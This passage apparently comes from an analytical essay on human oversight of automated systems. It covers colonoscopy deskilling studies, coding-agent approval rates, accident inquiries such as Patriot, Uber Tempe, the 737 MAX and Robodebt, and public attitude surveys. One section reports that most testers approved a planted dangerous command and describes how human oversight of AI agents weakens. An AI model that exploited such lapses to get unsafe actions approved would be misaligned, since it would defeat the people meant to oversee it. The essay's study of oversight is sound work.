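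The gap persisted in 2026. Michael Lowry, a hurricane specialist, reports in Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) that up to 6 September, Google DeepMind's model beat the official track forecasts, by as much as 30% five days ahead. The model and the official forecasts predicted storm strength about equally well, and a method that combines several models and corrects their biases did better than both.

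The forecasters were therefore less accurate than one of the tools available to them, partly by choice. A storm's path as predicted by a model can shift back and forth every six or twelve hours, and officials can't order an evacuation, cancel it and order it again. Forecasters wait to see whether a shift lasts, and accept some loss of accuracy in return for a steadier forecast.

DeepMind's model had the smallest average error for Hurricane Lowell, which brushed Hawaii in September, but the model's forecasts jumped around before settling on the right track. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the National Hurricane Center, judged that the official forecast had settled on the track faster and more consistently. One storm can't show that steadiness is worth a 30% larger error. To find out, someone would have to compare the evacuations and warnings that followed from each kind of forecast.

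Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, reports that its cars are involved in far fewer injury crashes than human drivers over the same distance. The result depends on how Waymo chose the comparison, and the company has an interest in the answer. The comparison is also with people driving by themselves, so it can't show whether a human supervisor would make the cars safer.

A low crash rate doesn't rule out serious weaknesses in rare situations. Suppose a driverless car entered a stretch of freeway closed for construction and tried to get round the police cars holding back traffic. Most human drivers would have understood what the police were doing, but if nobody was hurt, a count of injury crashes would not include the incident.

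### What good overrides have in common

The most successful overrides drew on relevant information that the system lacked. The hotline workers could see records that the faulty software had read as blank, and the skilled judges considered drug treatment and money. But extra information isn't enough, since the less skilled judges had the same reports and what they added to the score was mostly noise.

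Feedback may help people learn which of their hunches to trust. In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020), Lin, Jung and colleagues asked people to predict whether defendants would reoffend. People fell further behind algorithms without immediate feedback on each answer. Selective labels make feedback worse in real decisions, because a judge who wrongly jails someone never learns of the mistake, while a wrongly released defendant may end up in the news. Northwell's reviews partly solve this problem for radiologists, since specialists settle each disagreement and correct the patient's report where necessary.

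People who override well also do so selectively, when their evidence is strong. Northwell's radiologists departed from the AI on about 2% of scans, and the bail judges departed from theirs in 18% of cases. That contrast is suggestive, but a low override rate doesn't guarantee good overrides, since the skilled and unskilled judges had similar rates. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote, with little change in misconduct.

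A court that wants to let only its skilled judges override the algorithm can't yet reliably identify them from the records. With about 600 cases per judge, Angelova and colleagues could estimate what share of judges beat the algorithm, but their estimates for individual judges were generally too imprecise to identify which ones did.

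## Studies that follow people over time

A one-day test can't show whether people will still be able and willing to supervise a system after months or years of working with it. Bainbridge expected their skills to fade. Researchers have to measure people more than once to find out, preferably with the system switched off. Colonoscopy suits such studies because clinics already record how often each doctor finds something.

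### Colonoscopy without AI, before and after

During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one, and a higher rate goes with better prevention of bowel cancer. AI systems help by marking suspected growths on the screen.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for colonoscopy in late 2021. The centres belonged to a trial in which the AI came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so the same doctors kept doing some examinations without it. The researchers compared unaided examinations from the three months before the introduction with those from the three months after. They left out the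 first 100 examinations at each centre after the AI arrived, while doctors were getting used to it. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had about 28 years' experience on average.

| Examinations | Number | Found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After it arrived, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After it arrived, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

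Unaided detection fell by 6 percentage points, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5. The fall remained after adjustment for the patients' age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas found, the more dangerous kind, stayed at about 0.06 per examination, but these adenomas are too rare for the study to rule out a sizeable change.

Other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Doctors may have hurried, or the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long doctors spent looking. The two centres with the highest detection rates beforehand also had the largest falls, as would be expected if their rates had been high by chance that autumn. The rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%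 among the five female doctors, but only from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 male doctors.

The last row of the table is the hardest to explain because doctors using AI found adenomas less often than they had before it was introduced, even though AI had raised detection by an average of 8.1 points in 20 randomised trials. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that those trials may overstate AI's benefit, because doctors who use it on some days look less carefully on the others, which lowers detection in the comparison group. The same could in principle be true of MASAI, where 16 radiologists read scans both with and without AI. Another, simpler explanation could be that something unrelated to AI lowered detection for everyone that winter. Centres that never introduced AI could have helped settle this, but the study included none.

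### The replies and a Norwegian trial

In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may be redirecting their skill. When a tool reliably spots growths, doctors get less practice at spotting them and may put more effort into exposing hidden parts of the bowel. They call this "skill reallocation" and consider it unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities doctors need when the AI is absent or misleading. In another letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov cite eye-tracking research in which doctors' eyes moved less across the image when AI was helping, as if they were waiting for it to mark something. In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori describe their study as a source of hypotheses and call for rigorous trials.

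Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. They counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
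|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors performed better while they had the AI. After they stopped using it, their performance returned to about its starting level, adjusted for differences between patients, which suggests that using the AI had little lasting effect on their skills. The experienced doctors' performance hardly changed.

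The Norwegian result doesn't refute the Polish one. When researchers measured the Polish doctors' unaided work, those doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may wear off after doctors stop using AI. Their count also leaves out the smallest polyps. For the experienced doctors, the plausible range for the final phase is about 23% to 31%, so a fall of 5 points is still possible. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in that phase.

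An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), describes a third study, by Okumura and colleagues, of more than 4,700 colonoscopies over three years at one centre. Doctors' unaided detection of adenomas did not decline after the centre introduced the AI, and those who had already been good at it got better. The study team included developers of the system. Pedersen and colleagues add that doctors may improve over three years anyway, which could hide a loss of skill.

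*Augmentation or erosion?* treats the fall in the Polish study as an early signal, which seems right. There is some evidence that doctors change how they look for disease while AI is part of their routine, but very little evidence that they permanently lose the ability to do it.

### Pilots and programmers

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much automation they could use. The pilots' instrument scanning and aircraft control were mostly intact, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the mental tasks of manual flight, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigational step and recognising a failed instrument. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying did worse on these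 tasks.

The study tested pilots only once, so it can't show how much skill each had lost. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori cite other aviation research as evidence that heavy automation wears down manual skill. But Casner's distinction matters for anyone who supervises a machine, because a supervisor mainly uses the skills that held up worse. After five years of reading scores, the benefit official would probably still know how to fill in a decision form, but noticing that two medical letters contradict each other is more like keeping track of the aircraft's position, which was one of those weaker skills.

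People who start out with AI may never learn the skill. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Balepur and colleagues that students who used AI coding agents did better on their initial task but understood the code less well.

### From approving steps to watching and interrupting

An AI agent carries out many steps by itself. A coding agent, for example, reads a programmer's files, writes code and runs commands, and may ask permission before each action. A programmer who answers every request is "in the loop", while one who only watches and interrupts is "on the loop".

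Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on usage records to compare how new and experienced users oversee Claude Code, the company's widely used coding agent. New users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Experienced users, who had roughly 750 sessions behind them according to The Decoder, did so in over 40%. They also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, where a turn is one stretch of work by the agent.

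Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, not a loss of interest. That is plausible, but part of the rise in interruptions follows almost automatically when people stop approving each step, because someone who approves each step can refuse a bad one and has less need to interrupt. Also, the people who reach 750 sessions are the ones who liked the product enough to keep using it.

Independent sources confirm that many users remain active in supervising coding agents. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions, the most common type of user kept a stable goal and closely corrected the agent's work. Of the 203 developers surveyed in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when necessary.

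In that survey, 65% of developers had intervened because the agent misunderstood the task, but only 34% had done so because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the finished code were about as likely as the others to often approve at least one type of agent action without a close look (61% against 67%, a difference that could be chance). Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve actions this way (70%) than those who didn't (43%), perhaps partly because heavy users hear of more problems. These figures are self-reported, and the sample was not representative.

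### What an approval rate can show

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. This figure alone doesn't show that users approve requests without checking them because, as with override rates, very different reviewers can produce the same rate. In the invented cases below, each reviewer sees 1,000 requests and refuses 30.

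| Reviewer | Bad requests | Bad ones refused | Good ones refused | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 30 | 30 | 0 | 100% |
| Refuses at random | 30 | 1 | 29 | 3% |
| Overcautious, with a very good agent | 2 | 2 | 28 | 100% |
| Overwhelmed, with a poor agent | 200 | 30 | 0 | 15% |

If more than 3% of requests are bad, someone who refuses 3% of all requests must be letting some bad ones through. An investigator can't learn more than that from the refusal rate without knowing which requests were bad.

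Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

The company published these figures to support replacing most requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that people did poorly. The testers also had nothing at risk. Each saw only one dangerous command, so the drop from 17% to 5% compares different people and could partly reflect who was still working late in a session. Even so, low stakes alone don't easily explain such a low catch rate, and other work supports the finding. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day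 of an agent's actions and explicitly approved most of those that went beyond what the agent should have done. In their own interviews and survey, Salerno and colleagues found that how closely practitioners check an agent depends on trust, time pressure, the importance of the task and the consequences of the action.

People don't approve everything so readily. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes before it starts work. Some of those rejections are probably requests for changes rather than discoveries of serious mistakes, but people can at least read a plan and form a view of it, which they often can't do with a permission request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports involving agents and users' files and found that user review had played a part in 105. In 80 of those, the agent's actions were approved automatically, and in 31 the request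 showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

### The argument that oversight weakens the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising agents damages the abilities it depends on. In their words, "oversight degrades the overseer". Their argument runs as follows:

1. To supervise an agent well, a person needs attention, an understanding of what it is doing, critical judgement and knowledge of the work.
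2. Agents produce more steps than a person can follow, so people tire and fall back on shortcuts, such as trusting a fluent explanation.
3. People who delegate the work also stop practising it, and beginners may never learn it.
4. Developers may treat users' approval as a sign of success when they train the next system. If tired people approve whatever is easy to skim, training will favour confident summaries and oversimplified plans, which weaken judgement further.

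The usage data support the second step best. Testers missed most of the planted commands, and missed more after many requests. But fatigue within a session is different from lost ability, and may go away after a night's sleep.

The data fit the third step of the argument but don't establish it, because they don't show the same programmer getting worse over time. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions and found that people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. If skills fade without use, programmers should stay good at planning but get worse at the details, which they need to know to judge a command. Knowledge also seems to matter when things go wrong. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 15% of those run by experts in the subject ended in verified success, compared with 4%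 for novices. However, an AI model rated the users' expertise from the transcripts, and it may have rated people more highly when their sessions went well.

The rise in interruptions is evidence against the strongest version of the argument, in which people become passive over time. It is weaker evidence than it first appears, because developers mostly interrupt to get the program they wanted. They can become quicker to correct a misunderstood task without getting better at spotting a dangerous command.

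Mitchell and colleagues present the fourth step as a possibility, and approval rates can't be used to test it. Researchers would have to track whether new versions of an agent write plans that are easier to approve but no better.

They also respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The first argument is stronger than the second. People may well learn which of an agent's actions need checking, but only if they find out which approvals were mistakes.

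### When lost skill matters

Van de Sande and colleagues compare AI in colonoscopy to calculators and autopilots, but the two comparisons lead to different conclusions. Few people regret losing the ability to do long division by hand, and hardly anyone has to take over from a calculator. Pilots do have to take over from an autopilot, so they still need to be able to fly manually.

Whether AI improves colonoscopy overall depends heavily on the size of its benefit. Suppose AI raises the detection rate by 8.1 points when it is on, as in the randomised trials, and lowers it by 6 points when it is off, as in Poland. A clinic would then find more adenomas overall as long as the AI was off for less than about 57% of examinations. But if the doctors in the trials' comparison groups had already lost those 6 points, the AI's true gain is only 2.1 points, and the limit drops to about 26%. And if AI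 caused the whole change in Poland, the clinics there did worse even with it on.

This calculation covers only the times when the AI is off. A doctor who works with AI still has to dismiss false markings and find growths the AI missed, so even a hospital that never switches it off may need the doctor's skill every day. Someone must also notice if the system gets worse, and only six of the 48 participants in Schlicker and colleagues' heart-sound experiment reported noticing this. Skill loss is therefore harmless only where nobody has to check the system, take over from it or hear appeals against its decisions. The benefit agency could reasonably let its officials forget how to add up a claimant's income, but not how to read a medical letter, because claimants who appeal will need someone who can read one.

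### Practising without the system

Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled practice with the AI off, in routine work or in simulation, and separate records of doctors' performance with and without it. Levartovsky and Kopylov want such practice sessions for trainees. Mitchell and colleagues propose regular unaided work, rotation between assisted and unassisted tasks, and planted errors to show when someone's attention has slipped. None of the three publications tests these proposals.

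The Polish study accidentally tested one schedule of unaided work, with discouraging results. After the AI arrived, the doctors still did 47% of the examinations without it, far more practice than any hospital is likely to schedule, yet their unaided detection rate fell. If the AI caused the fall, lack of practice is an unlikely reason, since doctors with decades of experience would hardly forget how to find an adenoma after three months of using AI for about half their examinations. A more likely reason is that they got into the habit of waiting for the AI to mark possible adenomas, and more unaided days might not break that habit.

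Practice may do more for skills that people hardly use. Casner's results suggest that this practice should include the thinking as well as the handling, so an hour of flying by hand with the map display on would miss the thinking, which is the weaker skill. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 51% of programmers said they already worked without an agent when they wanted to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill, though the survey didn't measure whether this helped.

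Unaided sessions can harm patients if the system is good, because a patient examined on a day when the AI is off may leave with an adenoma that the AI would have marked. Simulation avoids that risk, but a hospital can also use real unaided examinations to check whether its doctors are getting worse. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the detection rate from 28.4% to 22.4%, it would need about 820 unaided examinations before the change and another 820 after it. A large clinic could collect that many in a few months, but not for each doctor.

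## Accident investigations and public inquiries

Accident investigators can spend years studying events that lasted a few seconds. They have recordings, witnesses and often legal powers to demand documents, so they can establish what the person supervising a system could see, how long that person had to act, what authority they held and what their organisation had arranged beforehand. Researchers can learn little about an organisation's arrangements from laboratory experiments, because the experimenter makes all the arrangements.

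### Patriot missiles and friendly aircraft

Patriot is a US Army system that finds aircraft and missiles by radar and shoots them down. In semi-automatic mode (level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale), it fires only if an operator approves, while in automatic mode (level 6), it fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system designed to stop a nuclear attack at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, in busier airspace, where it is much easier to misidentify targets. Hawley, an Army psychologist, had warned about this risk in an unpublished 1992 paper.

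Early on 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF's inquiry. The Patriot crew's radar showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They sent an electronic challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically and got no reply, most likely because the Tornado's transponder had lost power without the airmen knowing. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and the rules allowed them to fire in self-defence.

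The US Army had trained the Patriot crew that shot down an RAF Tornado in 2003 to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The crew's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They also lacked the codes for a second identification signal. The system classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, using criteria that were very broad because they covered models from all over the world. If the crew had held their fire, the Tornado's flight path would probably have changed enough for the system to reclassify it. They had the authority to wait, but almost all their information came from the system they were supposed to check.

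Commanders then put the launchers on standby, so that someone would check again before anything fired. On 2 April a Patriot still shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. According to Hawley, the system falsely reported a ballistic missile, and the officer in charge ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. In this account, the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired, though nobody had decided to fire. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives the official version, in which two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for a missile and the command centre ordered the launch.

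According to the official account, the operators grew more confident because their reports agreed. But the agreement between reports may have been weak evidence. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, explains that Patriot radars working close together on the same aircraft could produce false missile tracks, so the matching reports may have had a single cause. This is the correlation neglect that Amin and colleagues describe.

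A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that the Patriot missile system's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack but not a war with nine enemy missiles to engage and 41,000 friendly flights. It called for more operator control. An Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) suggests that changing the rules would not be enough, because some of the skills officers needed to track everything in the air had atrophied after 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles.

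After the second shooting, the Air Force went further than the task force and took away the Patriot crews' authority to fire, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often leaves too little time to ask for permission. No more ballistic missiles came, so nobody found out how much the extra human control would have weakened the defence.

### The Uber test car in Tempe

In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. Software was driving, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last six seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

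| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects the woman and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switches between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, discarding her past movements at each change | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and holds off braking for one second, with no alert | Looking down |
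| About 1 | | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | |
| 0.02 | | Turns the steering wheel |

The car's alert left the operator a fifth of a second to react, but an operator watching the road would have had much longer, because the street lights were on and nothing blocked the view. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. The operator's phone was streaming a television show, and the operator was looking down towards where it lay for 34% of the time the car was moving.

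Several of Uber's decisions made safety depend more on the operator. The software did not account for people crossing outside crosswalks, although operators said they encountered them routinely. The one-second delay was meant to prevent violent braking at false alarms, and Uber relied on the operator to act during that second but did not alert the operator when it began. Uber also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems interfered with each other. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed perfect sensors, Volvo's system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the speed to under 10 mph in the other three.

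Until autumn 2017, a second Uber employee sat in the passenger seat to log unusual events. Uber dropped that role after a tablet made logging easier, and could then run more cars. A camera filmed the remaining operator, but managers seldom watched the video unless someone reported a problem. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones.

The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor oversight among the contributing factors. It also criticised the decision to remove the second person from the car. Two people may not always watch better than one, since a second crew member made no measurable difference in Skitka's experiment, but a colleague in the car would probably have objected to the operator watching a television show.

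### The Boeing 737 MAX

The pilots of Lion Air flight 610, which crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, didn't know about the software that was pushing the plane's nose down. Boeing had fitted the 737 MAX with this software, called MCAS, which adjusted the tail to lower the nose if a sensor showed it was dangerously high. MCAS used one sensor at a time. Boeing assumed that pilots would deal with a malfunction within seconds by following an existing procedure, and left MCAS out of the flight manual.

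Indonesia's transport safety committee published its final report on the crash of Lion Air Flight 610 in 2019. A faulty sensor had set off a stall warning that shook the control column, and the pilots' instruments showed different speeds and heights. The nose then began to drop, and the crew brought it back up more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the sea about 12 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. The crew had full authority to use two cockpit switches that would have cut the power to the tail motor, but nothing in their training connected those switches with what they were seeing.

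A committee of the US House of Representatives reported in 2020 that Boeing had evidence against its own assumption about how quickly pilots would respond to the fault. In a simulator in 2012, one of the company's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result catastrophic.

By the time of the second crash, in Ethiopia in March 2019, Boeing had told airlines about MCAS and reminded them of the procedure. The Ethiopian Airlines crew cut the power, but the aircraft was going so fast that they couldn't move the tail by hand. When they restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again. Knowing about the system evidently wasn't enough to let the crew recover in the six minutes before the crash, which killed all 157 people on board. The NTSB agreed that MCAS had caused the emergency, but complained that Ethiopia's final report paid too little attention to how the crew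 had handled it.

### Robodebt

From 2015 Australia's welfare agency used Robodebt, an automated scheme with no human supervisor, to find people it had overpaid. It spread a person's yearly income from tax records evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, although benefits depended on what the person earned in each fortnight. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half. Averaging gives A$1,000 in every fortnight, so this person appears to have been earning while on benefits and gets a bill for money they don't owe.

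Staff had previously checked such mismatches themselves, for example by asking employers for pay records. The scheme passed that work to the recipients, who might need payslips from years earlier. *Robodebt*, an account by the Australian Greens political party, reports that the scheme claimed A$1.7 billion in debts from 453,000 people. At the peak in 2017, the agency was sending 20,000 notices a week without explaining how it had calculated the debts. The scheme was supposed to save money, but the later inquiry estimated that it cost the government a net A$565 million.

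Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes numerous tribunal decisions that rejected income averaging while the Robodebt scheme continued until 2019. The tribunal members had the knowledge to recognise the error and the time to explain it, but each could decide only the case in front of them.

The government then set up a royal commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry. It heard 115 witnesses, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). It concluded that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

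In IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, the lawyer Raymond Sun summed up the message as "There should have been a human in the loop". The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made more specific recommendations. It called for a clear way to challenge automated decisions, a plain explanation of how the process works, access to the rules for independent experts, and a body to monitor and audit such systems. It also recommended that the agency consult front-line staff when designing new programmes and that important tribunal rulings be easy to find. None of the 57 recommendations requires a person to approve each decision. Human approval would not have prevented the unlawful debts if officials had been instructed to apply income averaging.

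In August 2025 Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman reported almost the reverse problem in another welfare system, which cancelled the payments of jobseekers who missed their obligations. Parliament had changed the law in 2022 to require an official to consider the person's circumstances before cancelling a payment, but the agencies didn't change the software, which went on to cancel 964 people's payments. Both welfare systems used fairly simple automation, and official inquiries of this depth into decisions made with current AI are still scarce.

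### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can take the blame for a failure over which they had little control, which protects the system and the company behind it. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

The prosecution of the Uber operator fits the first half of this idea well. In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. In 2020 a grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

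The second half fits less well, because the operator could probably have prevented the death by watching the road. But the operator couldn't control how much depended on that. Decades of experiments had shown that people stop watching a dependable machine, and Uber had already caught 18 of its staff on their phones. The company could have predicted that some operator would look away, though not which one or when. Uber was responsible for a design in which looking away was enough to kill someone, but only the operator, who was responsible for looking away, got a criminal record.

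In 2017 the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* hit a tanker near Singapore after its crew lost track of which station was steering, and ten sailors died. The NTSB found that the touch-screen controls had made the crew's errors more likely. As Ding recounts, the Navy dismissed the ship's top officers, while nobody who had bought or designed the controls had to answer for them.

Investigations don't always blame the operator, however. The American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US investigators found no negligence by the crew that shot down the Tornado and disciplined nobody. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer in the F/A-18 case, which Hawley thought unwarranted, but Central Command decided against punishing anyone. The Robodebt inquiry looked at more senior people and referred six for investigation. The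 National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) covers those referrals. The moral crumple zone is a useful warning about what can happen to a nominal reviewer, such as the benefit official who signs a hundred refusals a day, but institutions don't always behave that way.

### People who were right to disbelieve the machine

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system falsely reported that the United States had launched a missile. Scharre (2018) writes in *Army of None* that the Soviet military feared retaliation at the time because it had shot down a South Korean airliner three weeks earlier, killing 269 people.

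Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer. By his own account, the system went on to report four more missiles, and he had a few minutes to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He had no power to launch anything himself. He told them it was a false alarm because he reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, he knew the system was new, and the ground radars showed nothing. Unlike the Patriot crew, he had some evidence that didn't come from the warning system.

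The Petrov false alarm is much less well documented than the other cases. The Soviet Union published no inquiry. A retired general made the story public in the 1990s, and most of the detail comes from interviews Petrov gave years after the event. The false alarm almost certainly happened, but how close it came to causing a war is much less certain, because nobody knows what Petrov's superiors would have done if he had given them a different report.

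A less famous rescue, with better evidence, took place the evening before the Lion Air crash. The same aircraft had the same fault with a different crew, and an off-duty pilot was travelling in the cockpit. They cut the power to the tail motor and flew on to Jakarta, but their notes for the mechanics didn't mention cutting the power. Investigators reconstructed the flight from the recorder, which they recovered only because the aircraft crashed the next day.

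People can also die when operators disbelieve a system that is right. In 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. Its Aegis combat system correctly showed the aircraft climbing, as an airliner would, but the crew reported that it was descending to attack. Ding traces part of the confusion to the display, which did not indicate whether a target was rising or falling. An engineer had pushed for such an indicator without success, so the crew had to compare successive readings themselves during a battle. An order to be more sceptical of machines, which might have saved the Tornado, would not have saved the airliner.

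### What accident files leave out

When someone catches an error in time, there is usually no accident and so no investigation. Petrov and the first Lion Air crew are exceptions because people found out about them. Suppose a system makes 1,000 dangerous errors and people catch 950 of them. Investigators will write 50 reports, each describing a person who failed to step in. If people had caught only 50, there would be 950 reports, and each would still describe a person who failed to step in. Removing the people would multiply accidents by 20 in the first case and increase them by about 5% in the second, but an agency can't tell from the reports alone which case it is in.

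Error rates also depend on the denominator. Two of the 11 targets that Patriot fired on were friendly aircraft (18%), but about 41,000 friendly flights took place, so Patriot fired on roughly one in 20,000. Neither figure shows whether operators should have had more control. If an operator had prevented one of the two mistaken launches but also blocked one of the nine correct ones, the number of errors would have stayed the same, and the incoming missile might have killed far more than two people. The Defense Science Board's call for more operator control may have been right, but it rests on a judgement about how operators would behave.

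Hindsight also distorts investigations. The Army board concluded there had been enough evidence to call off the missile that hit the F/A-18, but Hawley objects that this was obvious only afterwards. In Tempe, a police officer who repeated the drive could see a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet away, but the officer was driving at 5 mph and knew someone would be there.

Warnings from before an accident are better evidence, because nobody could have shaped them to fit the outcome. Ding cites a government audit that found Aegis had been tested unrealistically. The audit was based on interviews that ended months before the *Vincennes* fired. Hawley's 1992 paper and the Boeing simulator test are also warnings of this kind. Even these need some care, since people are more likely to remember warnings that came true.

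Investigators also choose which causes to examine. Ding counted more than 70 references to the captain in the Navy's 153-page report on the *Vincennes*, and none to RCA, the company that developed Aegis. Military boards usually consist of operators, who would rather not implicate the senior officials who bought the system. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper on AI weapons from Americans for Responsible Innovation, instead treats such failures as problems of design. It argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a weapon is in the field, and calls for certification before the government awards a contract. The Patriot and the 737 MAX illustrate that argument well, but someone who collected only examples of bad training could make an equally good case for training.

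A single investigation can establish that a particular arrangement can fail, and how. One fatal crash is enough to show that an alert a fifth of a second before impact is useless. But to learn whether a second operator makes a test car safer, Uber would have had to count near misses and timely takeovers with one person in the car and with two, on a route that its cars had already driven about 50,000 times.

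## What people want from a decision-maker, and whether accuracy is all that counts

A benefit agency could make fewer errors and still lose claimants' confidence if they object to software deciding their claims at all. Surveys can measure how common that objection is, but not whether it is justified. People's reasons for objecting may still point to something that error counts leave out.

### Surveys that don't mention accuracy

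Most people in Switzerland want a person and a system to share serious decisions, as Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025) found in *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*. They surveyed 1,514 people in early 2022 and 1,488 in mid-2023, after ChatGPT's release, and weighted both samples to represent the adult population. Respondents chose the best way to make each of seven kinds of decision, including hiring, medical diagnosis and the release of prisoners. The table shows their averaged answers.

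| Best way to decide | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 7.9% | 6.7% |
| AI decides and a person always checks | 30.0% | 26.1% |
| A person decides with AI advice | 42.1% | 40.6% |
| A person alone | 18.0% | 25.5% |

For the most serious decisions, about 40% of people in 2023 wanted no AI at all. These opinions are three years old, and the shift between the two surveys suggests that they can change quickly. Respondents also weren't told how accurate each arrangement was, so some may have chosen "a person alone" only because they believed people make fewer mistakes.

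### Surveys that state the error rates

Researchers can test whether people care about more than accuracy by telling them how often each decision-maker goes wrong. In *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers*, Bansak and Paulson (2024) had about 9,000 Americans compare judges, bank managers and algorithms with randomly varied error rates. Performance strongly influenced their choices. When performance was equal, they still preferred humans on average, though individuals differed a good deal.

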